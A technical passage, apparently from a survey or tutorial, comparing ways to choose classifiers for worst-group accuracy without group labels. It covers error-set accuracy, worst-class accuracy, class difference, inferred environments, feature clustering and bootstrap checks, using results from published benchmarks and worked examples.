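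CelebA shows how large the imbalance can become. In the tree of Garg and colleagues, the hard branches receive 73.3% of blond men and 28.7% of women who aren't blond. The training set has 1,387 blond men and 71,629 women who aren't blond, so at those rates the hard branches would receive about 1,000 of the men and 20,600 of the women. The branches come from the tree's own predictions, so the mistakes of a separate ERM model could have a different mix. Still, a group twenty times as numerous as another among the hard examples would have twenty times the influence on a pooled score.

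### Groups that barely appear in the error set

A group that the reference classifies well has almost no weight in $P$, so a candidate can do badly on it without lowering $P$ much. Suppose 100 of the 9,000 examples in the large group form a separate group, on which the reference makes two mistakes. If candidate N's accuracy on those 100 examples fell from 95% to 20%, average accuracy would fall by 0.75 points, $P$ by at most 0.33 points and $H$ by about half a point, while WGA would fall from 80% to 20%.

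This can happen when the data contain more than one shortcut. UrbanCars is a dataset of car images with two spurious attributes, the background and an object beside the car. Its creators found that improving accuracy on the minority groups for one attribute often reduced accuracy on the minority groups for the other. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* later improved worst-group accuracy by an average of 23% with the same kinds of method, by searching hyperparameters carefully and selecting models with true group labels. Some candidates therefore did well on both sets of minority groups, but finding them required group labels.

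In the same benchmark, the gap between average accuracy and WGA grew with the number of groups. Averaged over the methods tested, it was at most 5 points on datasets with four groups, nearly 10 with eight and 18 with sixteen. On the dataset with sixteen groups, several minority groups had low accuracy, and it was hard to find one hyperparameter setting that suited them all. A pooled score would not show this conflict, because gains on some of those groups can offset losses on others.

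A group's weight also depends on how quickly the network learns the spurious attribute. The benchmark includes two versions of a scene dataset that differ only in the objects added to the pictures. One version uses a single kind of object for each class, which a network learns early, and the other uses three kinds, which take longer to learn. ERM's WGA was higher with three kinds than with one (29.3% against 21.9%), but JTT's was lower (55.8% against 63.5%). With three kinds, the early model relied partly on the scene itself, so the methods that infer groups placed more minority examples in the majority. An error set from such a model would also miss more minority examples.

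Harm to a group that the reference handles well is easier to notice if the group is large. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on GRACE, a registry of patients with acute coronary syndrome, with groups defined by age and sex. They tuned without group labels, using worst-class accuracy. ERM had a WGA of 93.3% and an average accuracy of 95.1%, compared with 67.2% and 74.7% for JTT and 52.7% and 58.5% for AFR. Only about 4% of the patients died in hospital, so an ERM model's mistakes there are probably mostly deaths it failed to predict. JTT and AFR give such cases extra weight, which could easily reduce accuracy on the survivors. A floor on average accuracy would reject both models, but any floor up to 92.7% would accept the altered version of N.

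### A proof about omitted groups

Gourabathina and colleagues also prove a result about training with an incomplete list of groups. It compares ERM on the whole population with group DRO on the listed groups. They show that there is always at least one group for which, if group DRO leaves it out, one of the following holds:

- ERM is also optimal for the remaining groups.
- Some model that is optimal for the remaining groups has a higher loss than ERM on the omitted one.

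The proof uses the fact that ERM minimizes average loss, so a model that beats it on some groups must do worse on another. If a model is optimal for the full list and its group losses differ from ERM's, it must therefore do worse than ERM on some group. Removing that group from the list gives two cases. If the worst loss among the remaining groups can fall, the new optimal model must do at least as badly on the omitted group as the old one, because otherwise it would have been better for the full list. If the worst loss can't fall, the old model is still optimal, and it already does worse than ERM on the omitted group. A separate argument covers the case where every optimal model for the full list has the same group losses as ERM.

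This existence result doesn't imply that every omitted group suffers, and its first alternative allows for no harm at all. It also concerns training on the full population, whereas $P$ ranks finished models on a sample. But the first step of the proof also applies to model selection. If one candidate has the highest average accuracy on a given validation set, every other candidate with different group accuracies must do worse on at least one group. A developer who gives up average accuracy for a higher $P$ therefore always loses accuracy on at least one group, and neither $A$ nor $P$ shows which one.

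To measure the possible harm, Gourabathina and colleagues built synthetic data with one to four known groups and one unknown group. Two spurious features pointed in opposite directions for the known and unknown groups. Group DRO gave the unknown group no weight, while ERM trained on all the data. Accuracy on the unknown group was 6 to 40 points lower under group DRO than under ERM. In the worst case, with a single known group, it fell from 85.1% to 44.8%. These conditions are close to the harshest one could design, since the groups conflict directly and one gets no weight. In the example with M and N, the small group keeps a tenth of the weight, which is still too little.

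### Splitting the error set

Pooling causes the problem, so one remedy is to divide the error set, score each part separately, and take the lowest score. Dividing by class is easiest because the developer already has class labels. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* also divides by class.

Whether this works for M and N depends on the small group's class. Suppose the large and middle groups belong to different classes.

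| The small group shares a class with | Mistakes in the two classes | M's lower score | N's lower score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the large group | 240 and 360 | 29.2% | 39.6% | N |
| the middle group | 180 and 420 | 33.3% | 27.8% | M |

In the second row, accuracy on the large group's mistakes is the minimum for both candidates, although both classify at least 95% of that group correctly. When a group has few mistakes, they tend to be hard to correct, and some may come from wrong class labels. In the earlier example with 100 wrong labels, 95 entered the error set. If the wrong labels were spread evenly over the data, about 86 would be among the large group's 180 mistakes, and even a perfect classifier would score only 52% on those 180 examples. A minimum over parts of the error set can therefore come from the group that least needs improvement.

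Scoring all the examples in a group, including those the reference got right, would avoid this. The developer then needs a way to identify the group's members among correctly classified examples, and clustering is one option. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) clusters the training images by visual features, assigns the validation images to the same clusters, and uses the clusters as pseudo-groups to choose hyperparameters. The paper reports that this kind of selection is effective and that the full method beats other methods that don't use group labels on three datasets.

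GEORGE, an older method, clusters the features of an ERM model and trains group DRO on the clusters. It keeps the checkpoint with the best worst-cluster validation accuracy. Garg and colleagues collected the worst-group accuracy of GEORGE, ERM, and group DRO with true groups.

| Dataset | ERM | GEORGE | Group DRO with true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 90.7% |
| CelebA | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% |
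| UMNIST | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
| Coloured digits | 0.0% | 76.4% | 78.5% |

The clusters were nearly as useful as true groups on the coloured digits, but they closed only about a quarter of the gap on CelebA, perhaps because portraits vary in many ways besides gender and hair colour. The figures depend on both training and selection, so they don't show how much of the shortfall comes from choosing the wrong checkpoint.

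Clusters can also divide the data in an unhelpful way. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) trained ERM models that used one attribute as a stand-in for the class, but their accuracy gaps were particularly pronounced between subgroups defined by a different attribute. The results of group DRO and resampling also depended heavily on the choice of groups in all four datasets. A developer who groups mistakes by their most visible pattern may likewise end up with groups that have little to do with the shortcut.

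Each further division leaves fewer examples in each part. If a candidate's true accuracy is 50% on each of ten parts with 60 mistakes each, the lowest of the ten observed scores would average about 40% by chance alone. Garg and colleagues limit this problem by merging any hard branch with fewer than 20 training examples into its easy sibling. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) uses a decision tree to find patients for whom a clinical risk model is miscalibrated. It warns that estimates for the smallest subgroups may not hold up in new data, and recommends excluding increasingly small subgroups to check whether the pattern persists.

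If the developer could divide the invented error set perfectly, the small group's 60 mistakes would be enough to distinguish the two models. M corrects 17% of them and N corrects 75%, a gap of 58 points with a standard error of at most about 7. The developer would select N if the minimum part size were 60 or less, but a larger minimum would exclude the group and lead to M being selected. With a validation set of 1,000 examples in the same proportions, only about six mistakes would come from the small group, and any sensible minimum would exclude it. Splitting can therefore reveal a failing group of moderate size, but the developer needs more data to detect a very small one.

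### Hard examples and failing subgroups

All these remedies start from examples that a model gets wrong. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that starting point. Salaudeen and colleagues studied models trained on data from one source and tested on data from another, such as chest X-rays from a different hospital. In earlier studies, models that were more accurate on the original source were usually more accurate on the new one too. Salaudeen and colleagues asked whether that trend holds for every part of the new data.

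They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which new examples each model classified correctly. Their method, OODSelect, searches for a subset of a given size on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with accuracy on the original source. To guard against chance patterns, they chose the subset using some of the models and measured the correlation on others. On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the new data but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images. The table lists the largest subset they found on each dataset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

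| Dataset | New examples | Largest reversing subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon (tumour images), hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (objects in several art styles) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

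For comparison, on the examples that the models misclassified most often, the correlation was close to zero and rarely negative. The hardest examples therefore differed from those on which better models did worse. They include blurred images and wrongly labeled ones, which good and bad models alike misclassify. The subsets on which better models did worse were more coherent. In the chest X-ray data, these subsets had a higher proportion of patients with certain pleural conditions than the new data as a whole, and models with better overall performance did worse on these patients.

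Unlike a list of the examples that thousands of models most often get wrong, an error set from one reference also includes mistakes specific to that reference, and a candidate can still show real progress by correcting them. The examples that several references all misclassify are closer to such a list, because they are more likely to be hard for every model. But the study also points to groups that an error set can't cover well. On Camelyon, which has two classes, all the models performed above chance on the reversing subset. A reference model like these would classify more than half of the subset correctly, and those examples would never enter its error set.

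A correlation of −0.3 describes a loose trend across many models and doesn't imply that the best model on average becomes the worst on the subset. *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), an MIT News article, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, making a stronger claim, that the best average model could be the worst for 6–75% of new data, a range that matches the subset sizes in the table. OODSelect also searches for the subsets with the strongest reversal, and Salaudeen and colleagues accept that a dataset may have none.

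Their results are also relevant to clustering. When they picked the new examples furthest from the original data in CLIP's features, the correlation often stayed positive, and this simpler method missed the reversals that OODSelect found. A shortcut therefore does not necessarily fail on the examples that look unusual. OODSelect needs no group labels, but it needs hundreds of trained models, far more than most developers have to choose from.

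## Other criteria that need no group labels

A developer choosing among a few candidate models can use criteria that take less compute than a search over hundreds of models. Some use only class labels, and others infer groups from a trained network's predictions or features.

### Worst-class accuracy

The simplest rival replaces groups with classes. The developer computes a candidate's accuracy on each class and takes the lowest:

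$$\mathrm{WCA}(f)=\min_y \mathrm{Acc}(f;V_y),$$

where $V_y$ contains the validation examples of class $y$. If every group lies within one class, as on Waterbirds and CelebA, the accuracy of a class is a weighted mean of the accuracies of its groups. On the same data, it follows that

$$\mathrm{WGA}(f)\le \mathrm{WCA}(f)\le A(f).$$

A low worst-class accuracy therefore proves that WGA is low, while a high one leaves the question open.

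The main evidence for this criterion comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*. They trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets. For each training run, they used each of 14 validation criteria to pick a stopping point, and compared the test WGA there with the best at any stopping point in the run. Error-set accuracy was not among the criteria. The table gives the average loss of WGA in points. CheXpert, CXRMultisite and MIMIC-CXR contain chest X-rays, MIMICNotes contains hospital notes, and the other datasets not introduced earlier contain photographs.

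| Dataset | Class sizes | Average accuracy | Class difference | Worst-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | unequal | 30.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| MIMICNotes | unequal | 19.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| CelebA | unequal | 18.6 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| CivilComments | unequal | 13.7 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| CXRMultisite | unequal | 8.2 | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| Waterbirds | unequal | 7.2 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| NICO++ | similar | 7.1 | 27.2 | 5.3 |
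| MIMIC-CXR | similar | 5.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Living17 | similar | 4.5 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| MultiNLI | similar | 3.7 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| MetaShift | similar | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| ImageNetBG | similar | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Mean | | 10.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

Worst-class accuracy did best on 10 of the 12 datasets. The exceptions were CXRMultisite, where class difference lost slightly less, and CelebA, where a criterion based on precision lost 3.0 points.

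Much of this success has to do with class sizes. Switching from average to worst-class accuracy raised WGA by an average of 13.7 points on the six datasets with unequal classes, but by only 1.9 points on the six with similar class sizes. Average accuracy gives little weight to a rare class, and worst-class accuracy corrects this whether or not a spurious attribute is involved.

Choosing a stopping point is also easier than choosing hyperparameters. Yang and colleagues chose both, with 16 random hyperparameter settings per method, and found that selecting by worst-class instead of worst-group validation accuracy lowered WGA by less than 2% on average across methods. The drop could be much larger for individual methods. On CelebA, JTT's WGA was 70.0% when they selected the model by test WGA and 48.3% when they used worst-class validation accuracy, although the higher figure varied by about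 10 points between runs. On Waterbirds, the same change lowered JTT's WGA by less than a point.

### A failing group inside a successful class

A classifier that uses only the background of a Waterbirds image would get 95.0% of the landbirds and 95.0% of the waterbirds right on a validation set with the training proportions, because bird and background match that often. Its worst-class accuracy would be 95.0%, but its WGA would be zero. A second classifier with 93% accuracy on all four groups would have a worst-class accuracy of 93%, so a developer selecting by worst-class accuracy would choose the first.

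This weakness doesn't show up on the standard Waterbirds validation set because the backgrounds there are balanced. The background classifier gets only 50% of each class right, so its worst-class accuracy is too low for it to be selected. The size of the 0.8-point loss in the table therefore depends partly on how the validation set was built.

If a minority group makes up a share $q$ of its class, a 10-point fall in the group's accuracy lowers the class accuracy by $10q$ points. The drop in class accuracy is 5 points on the standard Waterbirds set and half a point at the training proportions. In CelebA's validation set, 182 of the 3,056 blond people are men, so the drop is 0.6 points. This may be why CelebA is among the datasets where worst-class accuracy lost the most.

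### Worst-class accuracy in later work

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, train the last layer of an ERM network to estimate both the class and its own uncertainty. They then retrain that layer, weighting misclassified examples by the uncertainty. They say they tested three selection rules (average accuracy, worst-class accuracy and WGA), but they publish no results comparing them. When there are no group labels, they use worst-class accuracy. The method reached a WGA of 92.2% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. These are good results, but they reflect both training and selection, so we can't tell how much the selection rule contributed.

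Gourabathina and colleagues ran a broader test. Their method, MARLA, gives more weight to held-out examples whose true class an ERM model considers unlikely. It finds the few directions in feature space along which those examples vary most, and corrects the model's outputs only along those directions. When they assumed no group knowledge, they tuned MARLA by worst-class accuracy. The last column shows results when it was tuned by worst-group accuracy over all groups instead. MIMIC-IV is a set of intensive-care records.

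| Dataset | ERM | JTT | Evidential Alignment | MARLA | MARLA, group labels for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 93.3% | 67.2% | 85.3% | 94.2% | 95.0% |
| MIMIC-IV | 72.1% | 72.1% | 57.6% | 78.2% | 79.0% |
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 71.2% | 78.9% | 90.1% | 90.7% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 48.3% | 65.7% | 82.8% | 85.0% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 51.0% | 48.4% | 71.6% | 72.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 65.1% | 65.6% | 69.7% | 69.6% |
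| CheXpert | 41.7% | 60.4% | 74.5% | 75.3% | 75.2% |

MARLA scored 0.8 points lower on average without group labels, with the largest drop again on CelebA. JTT and Evidential Alignment each scored below plain ERM on four of the seven datasets, though the gap on MultiNLI is within the variation between runs. So a developer who trains a robust method and tunes it by worst-class accuracy should keep ERM among the candidates. The ERM and JTT figures in the last five rows are identical to those of Yang and colleagues, so they don't count as a second test.

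Evidential Alignment's 78.9% on Waterbirds is 13 points below the figure Ye and colleagues published. They retrained the last layer on half of the standard validation set, which has balanced backgrounds, and their WGA fell to 83.0% when they used a tenth of it. Gourabathina and colleagues held out a fifth of the training set for their method. If they gave the other methods the same data, that would explain part of the difference.

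Worst-class accuracy can also fail when a group can contain both classes, because the inequality between WGA and worst-class accuracy no longer holds. This is apparently the case in GRACE, whose groups are defined by age and sex. A model can raise its worst-class accuracy by predicting death more often, which lowers its accuracy on survivors in every age group. This would explain why AFR had a WGA of 52.7% when tuned by worst-class accuracy and 87.6% when tuned by WGA. The corresponding figures were 67.2% and 90.2% for JTT, and 38.3% and 76.2% for CVaR DRO on MIMIC-IV.

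Worst-class accuracy suits problems where each group belongs to one class and makes up a fairly large part of it. When the groups are demographic and one class is rare, choosing a model by worst-class accuracy could easily give a worse model than choosing by average accuracy.

### Class difference

Li and colleagues proposed looking at the gap between classes instead of the lowest class. With $m$ classes, their criterion is the average absolute difference in accuracy over all pairs:

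$$\mathrm{CD}(f)=\frac{1}{\binom{m}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\big|\mathrm{Acc}(f;V_i)-\mathrm{Acc}(f;V_j)\big|.$$

The developer keeps the candidate with the smallest class difference. The idea is that WGA should be near its peak when all groups have similar accuracy. Li and colleagues show that a small class difference is necessary for this, because $\mathrm{CD}(f)\le\varepsilon$ whenever no two groups differ in accuracy by more than $\varepsilon$. Each class accuracy is a mean of group accuracies, so it lies between the lowest and highest group accuracy. The difference between any two classes is therefore at most $\varepsilon$, and so is the average over pairs. If the class difference is 20 points, then at least two groups must differ by 20 points or more.

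However, a small class difference does not guarantee high worst-group accuracy. The background classifier has a class difference of about 0.03 points on data with the training proportions, even though two of its groups have 100% accuracy and the other two have 0%. On the standard validation set, its class difference is only 0.05 points. Worst-class accuracy detects the failure on that set, but class difference doesn't, because it ignores how accurate the classes are. A model that guesses at random also has an expected class difference close to zero.

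Li and colleagues largely avoid this problem by applying the criterion late, after the network has learned the task. Their method, BAM, first trains the bias-amplified network described earlier, then continues training with extra weight on its mistakes. They use class difference to decide when to stop this second stage. They tuned both BAM and JTT with and without group labels.

| Method and criterion | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
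|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAM, WGA | 89.2% | 83.5% | 71.2% | 79.3% |
| BAM, class difference | 89.1% | 80.1% | 70.8% | 79.3% |
| JTT, WGA | 86.8% | 78.7% | 68.1% | 77.7% |
| JTT, class difference | 87.1% | 75.4% | 66.5% | 77.7% |

The loss averages about one point, and CelebA accounts for most of it. Li and colleagues also varied the sizes of classes and groups on three artificial datasets, and class difference fell as WGA rose in every setting they tried. They add that the relation holds as long as class difference doesn't stay around the same value. All of their datasets had two or three classes.

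The results are less favourable in the benchmark of Yang and colleagues, where class difference lost 5.5 points on average, compared with 2.4 for worst-class accuracy. The main cause is NICO++, a dataset with 60 classes, on which class difference lost 27.2 points. Without NICO++, the averages are 3.5 and 2.1 points. A network that has barely started training can be about equally bad at all 60 classes, so class difference may have stopped some runs far too early. Requiring a minimum average accuracy would exclude barely trained models and random guessing, but on data with the training proportions it would not exclude the background classifier.

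### Accuracy over cells of true class and predicted class

To detect the background classifier, a criterion has to separate examples within a class. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* does this with the cells mentioned earlier, which combine an example's true class $y$ with the class $\hat y$ that a biased reference model $r$ predicts:

$$V_{y,\hat y}=\{(x,y)\in V: r(x)=\hat y\}.$$

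The balanced version of the criterion is the mean accuracy over the cells,

$$B(f)=\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{y,\hat y}\mathrm{Acc}\big(f;V_{y,\hat y}\big),$$

and the worst-case version takes the minimum instead.

In the cells with $y=\hat y$, the reference is right. The cells with $y\ne\hat y$ are the error set, divided by true class and by the type of mistake. Error-set accuracy is therefore a mean over those same cells, weighted by size:

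$$P(f)=\sum_{y\neq\hat y}\frac{|V_{y,\hat y}|}{|E|}\,\mathrm{Acc}\big(f;V_{y,\hat y}\big).$$

In the earlier example with 150 mistakes from one class and 450 from the other, weighting the two cells equally lowers the candidate's $P$ from 45% to 36.7%. Equal weights give the smaller class more influence but make the result noisier.

$B$ gives more weight to the reference's mistakes as the number of classes grows. Half of the cells are for mistakes when there are two classes, but 90 of the 100 cells are when there are ten, so mistakes then get 90% of the weight. Some of those cells will be empty because the reference never confuses certain pairs of classes, and the developer has to leave out or merge the empty cells.

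The criterion also needs a reference that makes the right kind of mistakes. If the reference made none, only the cells with $y=\hat y$ would remain, and $B$ would reduce to accuracy averaged over classes. The paper warns of something similar for references that fit the training set entirely. To avoid this, it uses a linear classifier on a frozen network that learned its features without class labels. The paper tested this reference on a version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, in which each class was paired with a type of image corruption in 99% of training images. Over many hyperparameter settings, the correlation between the criterion and group-balanced test accuracy was 0.82 with this reference and 0.69 with one trained end to end on class labels. The 95% intervals overlap (0.72 to 0.89 and 0.59 to 0.77), so the advantage is plausible but not certain. This is one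 of the few measurements of how well such a score ranks separately tuned models, not just epochs of one run.

The full method, uLA, also uses the reference model's predictions to correct for the bias in training. It reached WGAs of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA, with no group labels at any stage. Bardenhagen and colleagues' method, which also selects models using the mistakes of biased reference models, reached 78.5% and 78.9% on the same datasets. The two methods differ in training and pretraining as well as in their criteria, so the 7.6-point gap on each dataset can't be attributed to the cells.

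The same paper includes a task where no validation criterion can work fully. The images show a robot arm holding objects of various shapes and colours, and certain combinations of shape and colour appear only in the test set. A group absent from the validation data cannot affect any score computed on it. According to the paper, even group labels give no advantage in selecting a model for this task.

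### Worst accuracy over inferred environments

Unlike an error set, inferred environments can cover whole groups. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* selects models this way, in a method called EVaLS:

1. Train a network by ERM, and split the validation data at random into a part for retraining and a part for selection.
2. Divide the selection part into two environments, using the ERM network's predictions.
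3. Divide each environment by class, which gives $2m$ sets.
4. Retrain the network's last layer on the retraining part, with equal numbers of high-loss and low-loss examples from each class, once for every setting under consideration.
5. Keep the candidate with the highest worst environment accuracy.

The score in the last step is

$$\mathrm{WEA}(f)=\min_{e,y}\mathrm{Acc}\big(f;V_{e,y}\big),$$

where $V_{e,y}$ contains the examples of class $y$ in environment $e$. For the second step, EVaLS uses an existing algorithm, Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL). It starts from the principle that one classifier should be the best choice in every environment, and searches for the split on which the ERM network violates this most strongly. On Waterbirds, a good split would put birds on matching backgrounds in one environment and birds on mismatched backgrounds in the other, since relying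 on the background helps in one and hurts in the other.

*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* compares this with EVaLS-GL, a variant that trains in the same way but uses true group labels for selection. The comparison isolates the effect of the selection criterion better than most evidence in this field.

| Dataset | ERM | EVaLS, inferred environments | EVaLS-GL, true groups |
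|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4% | 88.4% | 89.4% |
| CelebA | 47.4% | 85.3% | 84.6% |
| UrbanCars | 18.7% | 82.1% | 83.5% |

The differences are at most 1.4 points, well within the variation between runs. The candidates differ only in their last layer, so they may be easier to rank than models from unrelated methods. *Exploiting What Trained Models Learn for Making Them Robust to Spurious Correlations* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a workshop version, keeps the same criterion but describes the resulting WGA as "competitive", where the earlier paper called it near-optimal.

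Inferred environments can give better worst-group accuracy than group labels that cover only one of two shortcuts. The 2024 paper used images with an object to classify at the top and a digit or piece of clothing below it. Both the kind of picture below and its colour were correlated with the class. EVaLS-GL used labels for the kind of picture but not for its colour. EVaLS, without group labels, had higher accuracy on the worst group defined by both attributes.

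The method fails when the ERM network's predictions contain little information about the groups. The paper measures this by the difference in a minority group's share between the two environments of a class. This difference averaged 28.7 percentage points on the datasets with spurious correlations, but it was only 0.8 in the smaller class of CivilComments and 1.1 and 1.9 in two classes of MultiNLI. With differences this small, the environments are close to random halves of a class, so worst environment accuracy measures little more than worst-class accuracy. The paper leaves both datasets out of its EVaLS results. A developer without group labels can't measure this difference and may not notice that the split has failed.

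Gourabathina and colleagues got much lower figures for EVaLS without group knowledge: 80.7% on Waterbirds, 58.3% on CelebA and 40.6% on MultiNLI. The CelebA figure is 27 points below the original. They say the selection rule for this setting is worst-class accuracy, so the lower results may be partly due to not using the environment criterion. Their data splits and search ranges may differ too, and we can't separate these causes using the published figures.

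In several cases, the EVaLS paper got useful environments from a cruder split. It put a random, untrained linear layer on the ERM network's features and separated the examples this layer classified correctly from those it got wrong. The misclassified examples form an error set, but the layer never learned the task, so its mistakes can't indicate that an example is difficult. Any enrichment for a minority group must come from how the features are arranged.

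### Worst accuracy over feature clusters

Clustering skips the predictions and groups examples by appearance, as *Take One Gram of Neural Features* does:

1. Run the validation examples through a trained network and record its features.
2. Divide the examples of each class into clusters with similar features.
3. Score each candidate by its lowest accuracy over the clusters.

The criterion assumes that the spurious attribute is one of the strongest sources of variation within a class. If the clusters follow the attribute, they can reveal a drop in accuracy on a group that the reference model classified well.

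Results for complete methods based on clusters vary a lot. Li and colleagues list figures for GEORGE and for BPA, which adjusts each cluster's weight based on its size and loss. GEORGE had higher WGA on Waterbirds (76.2% against 71.4%) but much lower WGA on CelebA (52.4% against 82.5%). The two methods also train differently, but these results give little reason to trust one kind of cluster on every dataset.

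The developer also has to pick the number of clusters and can't check the choice against WGA. Too few clusters merge a small group into a larger one, and too many make the minimum noisy.

### The same two candidates under each criterion

Candidates M and N from the last section show how these criteria differ. M is 97% accurate on the large group, 90% on the middle group and 40% on the small group, while N is 95%, 80% and 80% accurate. N is the better choice for worst-group accuracy. Suppose the small group shares a class with the large group.

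| Criterion | What it needs besides class labels | M | N | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | nothing | 90.0% | 80.0% | M |
| Class difference (lower is better) | nothing | 6.4 | 14.8 | M |
| Error-set accuracy | a reference model | 60.0% | 50.8% | M |
| Mean over the four cells | a reference model | 76.1% | 72.2% | M |
| Minimum over the four cells | a reference model | 29.2% | 39.6% | N |

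Only the minimum over cells selects N, and as the last section showed, that result depends on the small group's class. If the small group shared a class with the middle group instead, every criterion in the table would select M.

Selection by environments or clusters would favor N if they separated the small group well enough. In the earlier case where the small group shares a class with the large group, M's accuracy on an environment in that class is $97-57q$ percent, where $q$ is the small group's share of the environment. N's lowest score is 80%, on the middle group, so N is selected only if M's accuracy falls below 80%, which requires $q$ to exceed 0.30. The small group is 1.1% of its class, so the split would have to concentrate it about 27-fold. If all 100 members were in one environment, that environment could contain at most about 235 examples from the large group.

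The example is hard because the small group is so rare. An error set is enough to reveal the background classifier's failure. If the reference also relies on the background, most of its mistakes are birds on mismatched backgrounds, and the background classifier gets nearly all of those wrong. Neither worst-class accuracy nor class difference reveals this failure on data with the training proportions. But error-set accuracy is more sensitive to wrong class labels. In the earlier example, wrong labels on 1% of the data lowered the highest possible $P$ by 16 points, whereas they would usually change worst-class accuracy by only about a point, unless one class is very rare.

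No published study seems to have ranked the same candidates by all of these criteria, or to have compared error-set accuracy with any of the others in isolation. Yang and colleagues compared only criteria computed from classes and overall performance. Li and colleagues compared class difference with true groups, and the EVaLS paper did the same for environments. The cell criterion has been tested against group-balanced accuracy, but only on one dataset. There is therefore no direct evidence on whether error-set accuracy selects better or worse models than worst-class accuracy, which is trivial to compute.

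## Checking the choice and deciding whether to label some groups

Without direct evidence on which criterion selects best, a developer has to test the selected model on the data at hand. The following checks need no group labels, and most reuse stored predictions. They can show that a choice depends on chance, on one reference model or on wrong class labels. But a model can pass all of them and still fail on a small group, so the developer also has to decide whether to label some examples by group.

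### Retrained copies and other reference models

A few ERM copies trained with new seeds serve as the baseline. In the invented validation set, such a copy has an error-set accuracy $P$ of 33%, so candidate Y, at 60%, corrects about 160 more of the 600 mistakes than retraining alone would. If the selected model scored no higher than the best copy, its training method would have shown no measurable benefit on this score, and the developer could keep plain ERM. If the copies range from 25% to 45%, a 10-point lead over one of them could be due to the seed alone.

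The developer should also retrain the selected model with a few new seeds. If the retrained models score much lower, either the original model is better than they are or its score was high by chance. Scoring the original on fresh examples will help to tell which.

Each ERM copy can also serve as a reference model, because its mistakes form another error set. With four copies, the developer can rank the candidates four times without further training. If the order changes between copies, the leading candidates are too close to separate with one error set. The order may instead hold across seeds but change when the reference is a briefly trained or bias-amplified model. In that case, the two kinds of reference make different mistakes, and the candidates differ in which mistakes they correct. Reading examples from both error sets may then reveal the group that accounts for the difference.

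Getting the same ranking with every reference model is weaker evidence than it looks, because models trained on the same data tend to learn the same shortcut. M could rank above N with all of them, even though M's worst-group accuracy is 40 points lower.

Some candidates, such as those trained with JTT, learn from a reference model's mistakes. If such a candidate scores much higher on the validation examples its own reference model misclassified than on those a fresh copy of that model misclassified, it has partly learned the reference model's quirks. In that case, only its score on the fresh copy's mistakes is comparable with other candidates' scores.

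### Bootstrapping the error set

A bootstrap estimates how easily a different validation sample would have changed the winner:

1. Draw 10,000 examples from the validation set with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Recompute every candidate's average accuracy, $P$ and harmonic score on the draw. The error set now consists of the drawn examples that the reference misclassifies.
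3. Record which candidate comes first.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and count each candidate's wins.

Scoring all candidates on the same draw keeps the comparison paired. In the earlier example, where two candidates are 5 points apart in $P$, the leader would stay ahead in about 99.7% of draws with 600 mistakes. With the same proportions but only 60 mistakes, it would stay ahead in about 81%, and the developer should treat the two as tied.

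The bootstrap accounts only for sampling error, so M would still beat N in nearly every draw. It also doesn't remove luck from the original sample. If a candidate won because the validation set happened to suit it, most draws from that set will suit it too.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

The table extends the earlier example of 50 equally good candidates to other numbers of candidates and mistakes. It shows the average score of the top-scoring candidate when all candidates have a true $P$ of 50% and independent sampling errors.

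| Mistakes in the error set | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 55% | 64% | 70% |
| 150 | 52% | 56% | 59% |
| 600 | 51% | 53% | 55% |

The top-ranked model is no better than the others and comes first because its error was the most favourable. The most favourable of 50 errors is usually larger than the most favourable of two.

Candidates usually do differ in quality, and then the winner is partly good and partly lucky. If their true scores have a standard deviation of $\tau$, the measurement has a standard error of $\sigma$, and both are roughly normal, the expected true lead over the average candidate is

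$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\times\text{observed lead}.$$

If $\tau$ is 4 points and there are 600 validation mistakes, about 80% of a candidate's observed lead over the average is real. With 32 mistakes, only 17% of the lead is real, so a candidate that appears 14 points better than average is probably about 2 points better.

This also distorts comparisons between training methods. If a developer tries 50 settings of one method and 10 of an equally good method, the first has an advantage of about 1.5 points with 600 mistakes and about 6 points with 32. Trying the same number of settings for every method removes most of this advantage.

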